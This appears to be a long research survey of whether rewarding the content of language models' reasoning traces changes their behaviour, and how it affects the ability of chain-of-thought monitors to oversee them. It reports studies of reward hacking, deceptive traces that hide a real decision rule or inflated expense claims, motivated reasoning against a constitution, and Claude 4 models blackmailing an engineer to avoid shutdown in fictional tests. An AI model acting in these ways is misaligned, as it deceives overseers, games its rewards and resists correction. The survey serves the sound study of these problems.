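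Kansal and Jha print a sample answer to a question about a 17-year-old with a bone cancer. The path for this question runs through brain tumours and the drug hydroxycarbamide, but the model mentions neither in its trace. It also claims that a 17-year-old is not yet of childbearing age, yet still picks the right option. Kansal and Jha take their accuracy gains as evidence that the model has learned to combine facts along the path. This example suggests that it can also reach the right answer without doing so.

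Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, used a judging model to check what the trace claims. They trained models that answer questions about images, and the judge gave each trace three scores of 0 or 1:

- *Logical coherence* requires a sensible breakdown of the problem, with no contradictions or miscalculations.
- *Factual grounding* requires that nothing in the trace contradicts the image, the question or general knowledge.
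- *Answer consistency* requires that the answer follows from the trace, without unsupported leaps.

The thinking reward is the average of the three. Shu and colleagues multiplied it by the outcome reward and compared training on the product with training on the outcome reward alone.

| Benchmark | Answer reward only | With the thinking reward |
|---|---|---|
| WeMath | 55.0 | 58.2 |
| LogicVista | 61.4 | 63.8 |
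| MathVision | 47.3 | 49.4 |
| DynaMath | 36.7 | 38.3 |

These gains of 1.6 to 3.2 points are much smaller than the 20-point improvement that Shu and colleagues report for their whole method. Most of that improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, before any reward was used. The thinking reward may not account for all of the smaller gains either, because the right-hand scores are identical to those of the finished system, which also had a reward for deciding whether a question needed a trace.

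Shu and colleagues also plotted the judge's scores during training. With the thinking reward, answers almost always followed from the traces. With the answer reward alone, they did so less and less often late in training. The rise in scores under the thinking reward is unsurprising, since the model was rewarded for the qualities being scored. The decline under the answer reward is more interesting, because the judge's scores had no effect on that model's reward. It suggests that traces can become less connected to answers when only the answer is rewarded.

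The line about the spoon would fail all three of the judge's checks. "I have considered permission" would fail the third if the model then edited the forbidden file. Unlike a word list, which checks each part of a response separately, the judge checks how the parts relate. But it can only establish that the answer *could* follow from the trace, so a model that settled on its answer first and then wrote a good argument for it would pass.

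A much cruder reward can still be useful if it has a modest purpose. In *Improving Visual Reasoning with Iterative Evidence Refinement* (2026), Shi, Mei and colleagues trained SIEVE, a system that can bring parts of an image back into its reasoning trace. The reward covered correct formatting, among other things, and a model could earn part of it by producing a pair of reasoning tags. When training left out what Shi and colleagues call a thought-richness reward, the model produced the tags with nothing between them. Response length stayed stable when training included that reward.

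Shi and colleagues' thought-richness reward, as they describe it, penalises traces that are too short and does not judge their content, despite its name. It is much like the 20-character rule in Kansal and Jha's reward. Shi and colleagues used it to stop one trick and left the quality of the text to the outcome reward. They show its effect on response length but not on benchmark scores, so it's unclear whether the restored text helped the model to answer.

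### A display of effort

A judge that looks for good reasoning can also reward the appearance of it. In Rubrics as Rewards, an existing method, a judge scores each response against a checklist and combines the results into one number for the whole response. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* that this number rewards visible effort, such as self-correction and repeated checking, whether or not it improves the answer.

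Xie and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The average number of self-correcting phrases per response rose from 0.9 to 25.4. The trained model repeated itself in 48.1% of its responses, for example by repeating paragraphs or starting again from the first step. Of those responses, 24.2% were correct, compared with 53.4% of the rest.

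The rubric probably isn't the only cause of the repetition. By the same definition, 56.8% of the original model's responses were repetitive, so training changed the kind of repetition more than it increased the amount. Training on correct answers alone can also make these phrases more frequent. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* found a tenfold increase in reflection words in Qwen3-8B without a rubric, and Xie and colleagues give no count for a model trained that way. Rubric training also did more than change the wording, because the rubric-trained model averaged 68.96% on six benchmarks, against 67.26% for their strongest baseline without a rubric.

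Their second objection is that a single score for a whole response treats good and bad steps alike, as in the train example. To measure how often this matters, they sampled 1,000 solutions from the same model before any rubric training and had a judge check each step. The judge found that 18.2% of the steps were wrong in responses with right answers, and 49.9% were correct in responses with wrong answers.

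Xie and colleagues solve this by having the judge assign each checklist item to a particular step, then applying that item's reward only to the tokens of that step. Average accuracy rose to 72.53%, and self-correcting phrases fell to 14.8 per response. A developer could reward a mention of permission in the same way, which would stop the bonus from reinforcing whatever else was in the rollout. But this would not connect the mention to the rest of the reasoning, and it might make a stock sentence easier to learn.

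### Changing the trace and watching the answer

None of these detectors establishes whether a mention influences the answer. A developer can find out by changing the trace. Write $x$ for the prompt, $t$ for the original trace, $t'$ for the altered one and $a$ for the model's answer. The influence of the alteration is

$$P(a \mid x, t) - P(a \mid x, t')$$

If the model leaves the configuration file alone in 90% of samples with the sentence about permission and in 40% without it, the sentence raises that rate by 50 percentage points. If the rate is 90% either way, the sentence appears to have no effect.

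The simplest way to alter a trace is to delete the mention and keep the rest. One researcher has described an informal experiment that went further and deleted the whole trace. The model wrote expense claims, and it earned more reward for larger claims but lost reward if its trace openly planned to lie. It learned to inflate the claims while writing innocent-looking traces, and it kept inflating them when the researcher scrambled or removed the traces.

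Deleting a single sentence is harder to interpret. If the trace goes on "so I'll only edit the parser", that conclusion is still there after the deletion, and a mention that mattered a great deal will seem to have had no effect. A developer can avoid this by cutting the trace off just before the mention and having the model rewrite the rest. Some continuations will mention permission in other words, so the developer has to sample many of them and compare those that do with those that don't. Even then, the two groups may differ in other ways.

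The developer can also find out when the model settled on its answer by cutting the trace off at various points and making the model answer immediately. If the model already gives its final answer when the trace is cut before it mentions permission, the mention came too late to have changed that answer.

Replacing the mention gives a more specific result. A neutral sentence of the same length controls for any benefit the model gets just from having more tokens. A sentence with the opposite meaning, such as "the user said I may edit anything", shows whether the model responds to the content. Shi and colleagues ran a similar test on SIEVE. Whenever the model requested a piece of the image, they gave it randomly chosen pieces instead of the relevant ones, and its accuracy dropped substantially. The benefit therefore came from what the pieces showed, not merely from inserting something.

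All these alterations give the model text it did not write, so it may react to the text's oddness as well as to the missing mention. They can also give conflicting results, as they did in a study of loan applications.

### Loans for Canadians

*Do models say what they learn?* (2025) reports preliminary research on training a model to follow an unstated rule. The experimenters gave Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct descriptions of invented loan applicants, listing their age, sex, nationality, education, job, income and expenses. The model had to reason about each application and then recommend approval or rejection. In the main experiment, the right answer was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. The reward depended on the recommendation and the format, not on what the reasoning contained.

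The model learned the rule within about 150 steps of GRPO and followed it for about 99.5% of 2,000 new applicants. It never gave nationality as a reason in its traces. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 42.8% of responses before training and 43.9% after, mostly in a summary of the applicant's details. A developer who watched only the mention rate would not have noticed that nationality now decided nearly every loan.

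The traces had also changed in how they described applicants' finances. In one example from the experiment, two 65-year-old men differ only in nationality, and each has expenses $1,090 above his income. The trace for the Canadian describes the shortfall as a minor concern and the $5,000 loan as relatively small, while the trace for the American describes the same loan as a significant portion of the same income and the risk of default as relatively high.

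To test whether this text influenced the recommendation, the experimenters took 1,200 responses whose traces never mentioned nationality. They changed the applicant's nationality in the prompt, kept the old trace and had the model make a new recommendation. They tried two variations in response to comments on the write-up.

| What the model kept after the change of nationality | Recommendations that stayed the same |
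|---|---|
| The whole trace, with no chance to add to it | about 85% |
| The whole trace, with the option of continuing | 75% |
| The first half of the trace, with the rest written anew | about 37% |

The model followed the rule so closely that almost every recommendation should have changed if it had written the whole trace again. Instead, a complete old trace usually outweighed the new nationality in the prompt, even though the trace didn't mention nationality. With only half of the old trace, the model switched more often to the recommendation that suited the new nationality. In one case where it could continue a finished trace, it added a single sentence that reversed the conclusion.

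The 85% is less impressive than it may seem. One commenter pointed out that the traces tend to end with something close to a verdict, for example that the applicant is "likely to repay the loan on time". A model that just copied the verdict would pass this test. On that view, it is surprising that as many as 15% of the recommendations changed.

The experimenters also tried rules based on sex, age, education, occupation and income. The model learned almost all of them, but for most rules the traces gave the deciding attribute as a reason only some of the time. Citing the attribute became more common during training if responses that cited it were right more often than the others at the start, and less common if they were right less often, as expected from the covariance between a phrase and the reward.

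A weakness in the judge appeared when the rule was to approve only applicants who spent more than they earned. The model's traces constantly mentioned income, so the judge credited them with citing the right factor. But the model gave a small surplus as a reason to reject and dismissed a deficit as too slight to matter. Each trace looked reasonable alone, and the absurdity was clear only when the traces were compared. A detector that scores one trace at a time, as nearly every trace reward does, would miss it.

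### Reasoning left over from training

One explanation for such traces is *vestigial reasoning*, named by analogy with organs that have lost their function. A phrase may become common early in training, whether or not it helps the model. Later, the model may learn to produce the answer directly from the prompt. Rollouts with and without the phrase then earn the same reward on average, so training makes the phrase neither more nor less likely on average.

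The loan model gave some support to this idea. When the experimenters made it answer without writing a trace, it still followed the nationality rule most of the time, with a small loss of accuracy. The model may have learned two ways to reach its recommendation, using the nationality directly when there was no trace and following the trace when there was one. That would explain why the trace outweighed the prompt in the 85% result. A model can respond to text that it doesn't need, so replacing the trace can reveal an influence that deleting it misses.

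A bonus for mentions would make reasoning text that doesn't affect the model's decisions more likely to persist during training. A model could at first use the sentence about permission to decide what to edit, then learn to decide without it but keep writing it because it is rewarded.

Critics doubt that vestigial reasoning is common in ordinary outcome training. They suspect the clearest examples come from prompts unlike those in training, or from rewards that penalised certain content in the trace. They also expect that even a small length penalty would remove most text that doesn't help produce the answer. Supporters of the explanation largely accept the point about length, but add that in the loan task such a penalty might remove the whole trace, and with it a clue to how the model learned its behaviour. They also worry that it would encourage the model to compress its reasoning into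 fewer, less readable words. There is also a concern, however, that a longer trace gives the model more room to hide something.

Another critic thought that the loan study overstated the trace's influence. The critic argued that the model decides from the nationality before it starts to reason, stores the decision in the trace, and reads it back at the end because nothing in training ever made the trace unreliable. The critic predicted that with longer training, or with some noise in the traces, the model would learn to ignore them and look only at the nationality. The experimenter who replied agreed that different training could have that effect, but noted that the model could have learned to ignore its trace from the start and did not. The critic suggested testing this by training the model on swapped traces, but nobody has yet reported doing so.

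### Rewarding influence itself

A developer who cares about influence could reward it directly instead of rewarding the words. Höth, Kersting and colleagues (2026) do this in *AtManRL* through *attention*, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it. After the model has written a trace and an answer, they reduce the attention to every token in the trace by giving each one a negative mask value, $c = -0.4$. This generally makes the correct answer less likely. They then keep the model's weights frozen and adjust the mask for 200 steps to make the correct answer likely again. This should restore attention to the tokens that the answer depends on while leaving filler suppressed.

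If a token ends with a mask value of $h$, the share of attention it has recovered can be written as

$$1 - \frac{h}{c}$$

A token that goes from −0.4 to −0.1 has recovered 75%. The reward is meant to grow with the average recovery over the trace, and Höth and colleagues add it to the outcome reward. They print the score as $h/c$, which is highest for tokens that stay suppressed. This contradicts their description and is probably a slip in the write-up. Rewarding the average recovery should make traces shorter, since filler lowers the average, and traces did get shorter.

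Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained with and without the new reward, then tested on 1,000 arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) and 1,000 general-knowledge questions (MMLU).

| | Tokens per trace, outcome reward only | With the influence reward | Solved within four attempts, outcome reward only | With the influence reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 186.6 | 104.4 | 90.0% | 89.6% |
| MMLU | 240.0 | 129.5 | 78.5% | 78.6% |

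Nearly half of the text was unnecessary, which is some evidence that outcome training leaves text in traces that the model doesn't need. On the arithmetic problems, common words such as "the" became rarer, and numbers and symbols took up more of the trace. But a problem counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded, which could hide a drop in the accuracy of single attempts. There is also no comparison with a simple length penalty, which might have shortened the traces just as well.

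Höth and colleagues describe influence as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful trace, and they have not yet tested whether their traces are more faithful. In the loan study, the traces strongly influenced the recommendations, so a reward for influence might well have scored them highly, but the reason stated in them was the shortfall when the real reason was nationality.

A developer could still use influence to make a bonus for mentions harder to earn with a stock sentence, by rewarding a mention of permission only if suppressing it makes the right action less likely. Honest mentions would sometimes go unrewarded, for example when the model notes that it has permission and then does what it would have done anyway. Höth and colleagues also warn that their reward may discourage phrases such as "wait, let me rethink", which can mark the point where a model abandons a mistake. The method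 also takes a lot of computation, because every rollout needs its own 200 steps of optimisation. Höth and colleagues used 48 data-centre processors to train a model of only 3 billion parameters.

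## Does changing the trace change what the model does?

A developer who rewards mentions of honesty usually wants the model to be more honest, not just to mention honesty more often. The hypothesis is that training a model to consider honesty, or the welfare of a third party, in its trace will change its choices on new tasks accordingly. This hypothesis could be false even if a sentence in the trace influences the answer that follows it, because the model might write or use that sentence only on tasks like those in training.

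Suppose a model writes advertisements for used cars. A seller mentions that the heater fails in cold weather and asks for an advertisement that will sell the car quickly. During training, the developer rewards traces in which the model considers the buyer. If the hypothesis is right, the model will start to disclose the faulty heater, and it will also disclose damp in a flat it is asked to advertise, even though it was never trained on advertising flats.

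### What would an adequate test need?

The developer could train two copies of the model from the same starting weights, one with a bonus for considering the buyer and one with a bonus for something irrelevant, such as the time of year. The effect to measure is

$$\Delta = P_{\text{buyer}}(\text{discloses the fault}) - P_{\text{season}}(\text{discloses the fault})$$

with both probabilities taken over new tasks. The hypothesis predicts that Δ is above zero. The test has four requirements:

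- *A trace reward that works.* If the mention rate doesn't rise, a Δ of zero is uninformative.
- *No reward for the conduct.* If the reward also favoured honest advertisements, the model could learn to write them without any help from the trace. Such a reward can slip in unnoticed. A judge that checks whether the answer follows from the trace will pay more for an honest advertisement after a trace about honesty. A correctness gate has the same effect wherever the right answer is the honest one.
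- *Held-out tasks.* These should differ from the training tasks in more than names and numbers.
- *A control that rewards an irrelevant concept.* Any trace reward may lengthen the trace or make the model deliberate more, and a bonus for mentioning the season would do that too. A random reward is a weaker control, because it has no covariance with any phrase and so doesn't push the text in any particular direction.

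The test also needs enough tasks. If each copy writes one advertisement for each of 50 tasks and about a quarter of the advertisements disclose the fault, the standard error of Δ is roughly 9 percentage points. The test could then easily miss a real 10-point effect or show one that is only due to chance.

It is tempting to skip the training and compare existing rollouts that mention the buyer with rollouts that don't. Write p for the mention rate, h₁ for the share of rollouts with the mention that disclose the fault, and h₀ for the share without it that do. The overall rate of disclosure is

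$$p\,h_1 + (1-p)\,h_0$$

Suppose p is 10%, h₁ is 80% and h₀ is 60%, so overall disclosure is 62%. If a reward raised p to 90% without changing h₁ or h₀, disclosure would rise to 78%. But perhaps the model mentions the buyer mostly when it is going to be honest anyway. The reward would then add mentions to rollouts that were going to hide the fault, so h₁ would fall and overall disclosure would stay at 62%. We can find out which happens only by training the model.

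### Rewards for moral reasoning

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) comes close to such a test. Singh trained models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other in any one round but both do better if they keep cooperating. The opponent copied the model's previous move. The reward was the payoff from the game plus half of a judge's score for the model's moral reasoning. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored whether the reasoning fitted duty-based ethics, how good it was, whether it supported the action, and whether it showed what Singh calls gamification.

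The test tasks were short stories with four possible choices. In one, a poor family can't pay for a sick child's medicine while a wealthy customer waits impatiently. Singh's annotations rate each choice from 0 to 1 on harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness. The average is the model's score, so lower is better. Singh also put hostile personas into the system prompt, such as a scheming courtier from *Game of Thrones* or an economist who claims to have proved that moral reasoning is a bias.

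The table gives results for Google's open model Gemma-2-27B on 205 stories, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Score without a persona | Average rise under hostile personas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | +0.175 |
| Random reward | 0.058 | +0.177 |
| Random reward, personas in training | 0.062 | +0.168 |
| Reward for moral actions, personas in training | 0.041 | +0.045 |
| Reward for moral reasoning, personas in training | 0.045 | +0.030 |

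The untrained model already chose well without a persona, so it had little room to improve there. The personas made its choices worse, and training on moral reasoning removed about five-sixths of that deterioration. The runs that trained with personas used them in a quarter of episodes, but this exposure can't fully explain the improvement, because it had almost no effect when the reward was random. In a smaller experiment with 30 stories, the reasoning reward also worked about as well without personas in training.

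Moving from a two-player game to stories about medicine and whistleblowing is a demanding test of transfer. The reward for conduct also seems to have mattered less than one might fear. Singh's model cooperated in over 95% of rounds before any training, so there was little room to increase cooperation. In the smaller experiment, the game's payoff alone hardly changed the response to personas. However, the judge scored whether the reasoning supported the action, so its reward still depended partly on conduct.

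Singh's random reward shows that not just any training would have had this effect, but rewarding careful reasoning in general might have. For example, a judge that rewarded well-organised reasoning about the weather might also have made the model harder to distract with a persona. Singh lists the lack of a control using a structured judge with no moral content as a limitation.

The result for moral actions is harder to explain. Only 10 of the 3,040 rollouts in that run qualified for the action reward, yet the model gained most of the same resistance. Singh suggests that rare rewards may still steer training in a consistent direction. Alternatively, something else in the set-up may have made both models more resistant. Until someone identifies the cause, we should be less confident in the result for reasoning too.

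The reasoning reward also made the model worse at a different moral task. On 200 yes-or-no questions about whether an action is wrong or an excuse is reasonable, accuracy fell from 78% to 68% because the model changed its judgements. A developer can't assume that moral reasoning on one kind of task will improve moral choices on every other kind.

Results for smaller models are less clear. For Gemma-2-9B, in the experiment with 30 stories, the average rise under personas fell from 0.180 to 0.061, but role-play as a fictional character worked as well as before. For Llama-3.1-8B, the intervals overlapped too much to establish any effect. Singh also discusses a 2-billion-parameter model for which the judge's scores hardly varied between episodes. Singh thinks this model learned to sound moral without acting morally, and that the gap between the two narrows as models grow. This is best treated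 as a guess because it is based on only a handful of models.

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) used a reward much closer to a plain bonus for mentions. They trained the open model Qwen3-4B-Base to reason in the style of one ethical theory at a time. Each listed word from the theory's vocabulary earned 0.3, up to a total of 2.0. The model also earned 3 for the decision that the theory favours, lost 1 for the opposite decision and lost 3 for an unclear one. The favoured decision therefore always scored higher, since a wrong decision scored at most 1 even with the full keyword bonus.

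An and Du trained on 119 dilemmas and tested on 50 others, with prompts that named no ethical theory. Alignment with utilitarianism, which favours the action with the best consequences, rose from 0.207 to 0.964 on a scale from 0 to 1. Alignment with duty-based ethics rose from 0.207 to 0.657, then declined as training continued. Training for virtue ethics, which asks what a good person would do, brought no improvement.

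These scores look more dramatic than the underlying choices. An and Du pass the rates of agreement with the three theories through a softmax, which converts them into shares that add up to 1 and here exaggerates the differences. They also report each model's best score on the test dilemmas at any point in training. The larger problem for the hypothesis is that training also rewarded the decision directly. A model could learn to make utilitarian choices from that reward alone, and An and Du report no run without the keyword bonus.

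Other work on safety reasoning has the same limitation. *InvThink* (2025) trains a model to imitate traces that consider possible failures, then uses GRPO with a safety reward computed only from the final response.

*Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model to decide whether to intervene or hold back. One version of the training rewarded correct decisions, and another added a bonus when the decision depended on the reasoning trace.

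| Model | Accuracy of decisions (macro-F1) | Dependence on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.536 | +0.126 |
| Reward for correct decisions | 0.520 | +0.046 |
| With the dependence bonus | 0.500 | +0.080 |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance. The bonus seems to have prevented some, but not all, of the loss of dependence on the trace that came with ordinary training. A developer who wants the trace to control what the model does may have to counteract the outcome reward just to keep the influence the trace already has.

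### Clean answers, suspicious traces

Some of the most suggestive evidence comes from imitation rather than rewards. In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one, which the researchers counted as reward hacking. A system prompt urged the model to pass the tests even if that required a special case, and it wrote one in 28% of its responses.

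The experimenters then sampled ten responses per problem and kept only honest solutions, checking many of them by hand. This left 146 examples. They removed the encouraging system prompt and fine-tuned the model to imitate the traces and solutions. After training, the model hacked more often on new problems of the same kind, although it had seen no hacked solutions in training. When they left the encouraging prompt in place during training, hacking became less common.

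A likely reason is the content of the traces. Half of them mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noticed that a test was wrong. In one, the model notes that it could build a workaround for the incorrect expectations, then decides to write the correct logic first. Training on such text makes the model more likely to consider a workaround, and it may not reject the idea on a new problem.

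The experimenters also worried that hidden patterns in the text were responsible, much as preferences for animals spread through lists of numbers in Kim and Choi's experiment. Such patterns mostly affect models with the same starting weights as the model that wrote the text, so the experimenters trained other OpenAI models on the examples from GPT-4o-mini. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before training. In all three, it ended higher than after training with the encouraging prompt in place. Hidden patterns can't easily explain that difference, though they may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini.

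The experimenters report that this training produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on examples that were all hacks. One critic objected that the comparison is misleading because the ordinary training kept the system prompt that asked for hacks, so the model may have learned to hack only on request.

Several readers suggested training the model on the solutions alone, or with the suspicious parts of the traces rewritten, and the experimenters agreed that both would be valuable. If hacking still rose without the traces, something in the solutions must be the cause. Without these runs, the experiment makes it likely that the content of the traces changed the model's behavior, but doesn't prove it. The experiment also covers only one kind of programming problem, and it trained the model to imitate traces, which is different from scoring the traces a model writes.

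Anthropic has worked on the opposite case, in which the added reasoning is meant to improve conduct. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained its models after finding that Claude 4 models, like other developers' models, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. According to a secondary summary, Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses cut the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%, or to 3% when the responses included ethical deliberation.

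If the summary is accurate, the examples in both sets showed the same conduct, so the deliberation accounts for the difference. Clauday also reports that 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens that resembled the blackmail test. The user faces the dilemma in the advice data, while the model faces it in the test, so the model seems to have carried something over from advising to acting. The summary gives no comparison with an equal amount of irrelevant deliberation, so some of the benefit could come from deliberating at all.

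### When the reward depends on the choice

Changing what a model does can also change its trace. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) rewarded a model's choices and studied the effect on its reasoning. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct separately for five tendencies: complying with harmful requests, preferring safe options, preferring risky options, taking rewards now, and waiting for larger rewards later. For the last four, a program scored only the model's recommendation. Each training set had fewer than 240 examples, and the model usually reached the maximum reward within ten rounds of training.

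Howe and Carroll then tested each model on new examples with a *constitution* in the prompt, a list of principles that required the opposite of what the model had learned. All the models increasingly broke the principles and justified doing so in their traces. For example, a model trained to avoid risk was told to follow a "Principle of Payoff Maximization". It picked the guaranteed option and argued that certainty was the highest potential reward.

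Howe and Carroll call this *motivated reasoning*, which means arguing towards a conclusion already chosen. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate each trace from 1 for genuine to 5 for fully motivated. Over training, the ratings rose from mostly genuine to highly motivated as obedience to the constitution fell. Because the two changed together, the study doesn't establish that the choice changed before the trace. The rater's instructions also listed ignoring the constitution as a sign of reasoning that isn't genuine, so some of the link between the two measures comes from how the rating was defined.

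The test prompts also encouraged the behaviour. Except in the task with harmful requests, the prompt first asked the model what it wanted to do, then asked how the principles supported that choice and told the model to explain away any apparent conflict. A model that follows these instructions will rationalise. Howe and Carroll acknowledge that asking for a preference first increases motivated reasoning, but they still found a meaningful increase when the prompt only told the model to work through the principles.

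This result counts against simply rewarding mentions. The traces name the principles, which would satisfy a detector, but the model then does what the principles forbid. A judging model can also be misled by the reasoning. In one example, the constitution required the option with the greatest long-term value, but the model chose an ordinary sword now over a legendary one in a year. The judge read the model's argument that it might not need the better sword by then and marked the choice as correct. Such errors were rare, and when Howe and Carroll showed the judge the answers without the reasoning, it identified the wrong ones.

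A model's behavior can also change while its trace stays the same. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained open models on tasks they could cheat on. With a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from its original outputs, the models learned to cheat while their traces described an honest attempt. The penalty may have caused this directly, if cheating earned enough reward to outweigh it and changing the trace's wording did not.

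Golechha and colleagues found more misbehaviour on unrelated tests when they trained without the penalty. But the penalty limits every change to the policy, including changes that have nothing to do with the trace, so the comparison can't show whether honest-looking traces kept the cheating from spreading to other behaviour.

### Changing what a model considers without scoring traces

Training on invented documents is another way to make a model consider a third party. In one project, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,700 of them, such as memos and research abstracts, in which institutions treat animal welfare as a normal part of their work. The approach that considers the animals' welfare always works better in these documents, though none of them includes an instruction to care about animals.

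The test used questions that involve animals indirectly. In one, a user asks whether to buy a shahtoosh shawl. Making one kills at least three endangered antelopes. A judging model scored whether the answer took the animals into account. The researchers compared training on the documents with instruction tuning, which trains the model on example questions and answers. They then gave both models further ordinary fine-tuning to see whether the effect would last.

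| Later ordinary fine-tuning | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a large advantage at first, but it disappeared after 5,000 further training examples. The initial comparison is also uneven, because the documents contained 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the questions and answers contained only 0.19 million. The researchers conclude that a developer would need a way to preserve the effect through later training. Neither Singh nor An and Du report how their models behaved after further training on other things, so nobody yet knows whether a trace reward would last longer.

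The evidence on transfer is better. The documents never mentioned compassion for humans, but on questions about it the trained model scored 11 percentage points higher than a copy trained on documents about urban density. The studies of trace rewards lack a control like this, trained on unrelated material. The difference persisted after later instruction tuning. The main weakness is that the test measures what the model considers in its answer, so a model that mentions the antelopes and then recommends the shawl might still do well. The original test had only 26 questions, and the researchers haven't checked the judge against human raters.

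### Three explanations

If training changes both what a trace mentions and what the model does, at least three explanations are possible. The trace may *cause* the choice, as when writing about the buyer leads the model to disclose the fault. Both may come from a *shared disposition*, such as a general concern for other people that training has strengthened. Or the model may make the choice on other grounds and *rationalise* it in the trace.

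The explanations predict different results for a model trained with a bonus for considering the buyer.

| Test | Trace causes the choice | Shared disposition | Trace rationalises the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, with a trace | Discloses more faults | Discloses more faults | Mentions the buyer more, discloses no more faults |
| New tasks, with no trace | The improvement disappears | The improvement remains | There is no improvement to lose |
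| The untrained model's trace in place of its own | Discloses about as often as the untrained model | Still discloses more | Discloses about as often as before, whatever the trace |

For the last row, an experimenter would have to leave out the statement at the end of the trace that nearly gives the verdict. Such statements complicated the loan study. Researchers who intervene inside models have had a related problem because the intervention can itself change how the model reaches its answer.

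There is good evidence that traces can affect choices. Researchers inserted artificial reasoning into traces across 45,000 samples from three reasoning models, and this reliably changed the answers. In the loan study, an old trace usually affected the decision more than a change in the applicant's nationality did. The increase in hacking after training on clean solutions fits this explanation well, because the traces contained reasoning about hacking even though the solutions contained no hacking.

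Traces may influence some choices less than others. Other researchers found attention heads (small components that carry information between tokens) that help a model refuse harmful requests by attending less to the trace. If refusals generally work this way, a reward that changes only the trace might do little to make a model refuse more reliably.

Most of the evidence for a shared disposition comes from models' internals. OpenAI studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it misbehave much more widely. It found an internal direction, which it calls a misaligned persona, and could strengthen or weaken the misbehaviour by adjusting it. Reasoning models with this problem sometimes described themselves in their traces as having a "bad boy persona". The misbehaviour and the trace seem to reflect the same internal change. Mentions of goblins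 in OpenAI's models also spread well beyond the personality that earned the reward.

Singh found something similar for moral reasoning. Adding a single vector to the activations of the untrained Gemma model reduced the average rise under hostile personas from 0.173 to 0.054, which is 83% of the effect of training. Singh says the vector did poorly against role-play, where it lowered the score by only 29%, but training lowered that score by only 40%. The vector had no effect when Singh added it only at the last token, so it may work partly by changing the reasoning the model writes. In that case, the result would also fit a causal role for the trace.

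Howe and Carroll observed what is best described as rationalisation, but they rewarded the model's choices rather than its trace. A model trained to prefer safe options can be expected to produce arguments for them, but a bonus for considering the buyer doesn't favour any particular choice that the model would then have to justify. Their study shows that a trace can change to match a model's behaviour, but it is weak evidence that rewarding the trace would leave behaviour unchanged.

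The experiments with clean solutions and with moral reasoning make it more likely than not that training a model on the considerations in its trace can change what it does, at least on some tasks. They don't show how the training has this effect. The direct test would be to run a model trained with a trace reward with its trace removed or replaced, but none of these studies reports doing so.

The answer affects what a developer should do. If the trace causes the choice, the benefit of a trace reward could vanish on tasks that the model can do without writing anything down, and newer models can do more of these. If one disposition produces both the trace and the choice, the benefit could survive without a trace, but a developer might be able to produce the same disposition with documents or worked examples instead of scoring the trace.

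## Should developers reward the content of reasoning?

People and monitoring programs read a model's reasoning trace to find out what it is doing, and a developer who rewards the trace changes the text they read. The model may reason better while its overseers learn less about it. Supporters and opponents of scoring traces disagree mostly about how much less the overseers learn and whether the better reasoning justifies it.

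### What supporters hope to gain

A developer who grades only the repair of a program can't teach a model to check first whether it may edit the file. Supporters of rewarding reasoning can also cite DeepSeek's readable traces, Yu and colleagues' shorter responses, the higher scores Zhang and colleagues measured, and the resistance to hostile personas that Singh's models gained. Shu and colleagues saw answers follow from traces less and less often when only the answer earned a reward, so leaving the trace unscored doesn't protect it.

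OpenAI opposes scoring the traces of frontier models, but its researchers conceded in March 2025 that optimizing traces directly for particular criteria may improve performance in the short run. They still advised against applying strong pressure of this kind. The blogger thezvi quotes their recommendation in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

### What overseers could lose

The opponents' main concern is *monitorability*. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines it as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest in a model's behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model. The property may be misconduct, such as deception, or something harmless, such as whether the model used a particular hint.

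OpenAI gives two reasons to expect an unscored trace to be informative. Training doesn't punish the model for what it writes there, so the model has no incentive to leave anything out. Training also favours traces that lead to good answers, so their contents should bear on the answer. A trace reward removes the first reason, and it weakens the second if the model can earn the reward with text that doesn't help it answer. Heavy training against expressed bad intent has led models to omit the intent from their traces while the misconduct continued.

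OpenAI built 13 evaluations with 24 environments to measure monitorability. In some evaluations, the experimenters change one thing about the task and test whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning trace why the model's behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor must identify the steps the model took. In the rest, the monitor predicts something measurable about the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

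The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor catches by the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. In almost every setting, monitors did much better with the trace than with actions and answers alone. They also did better when the model reasoned for longer. But monitorability was very low on one test of whether models flatter users.

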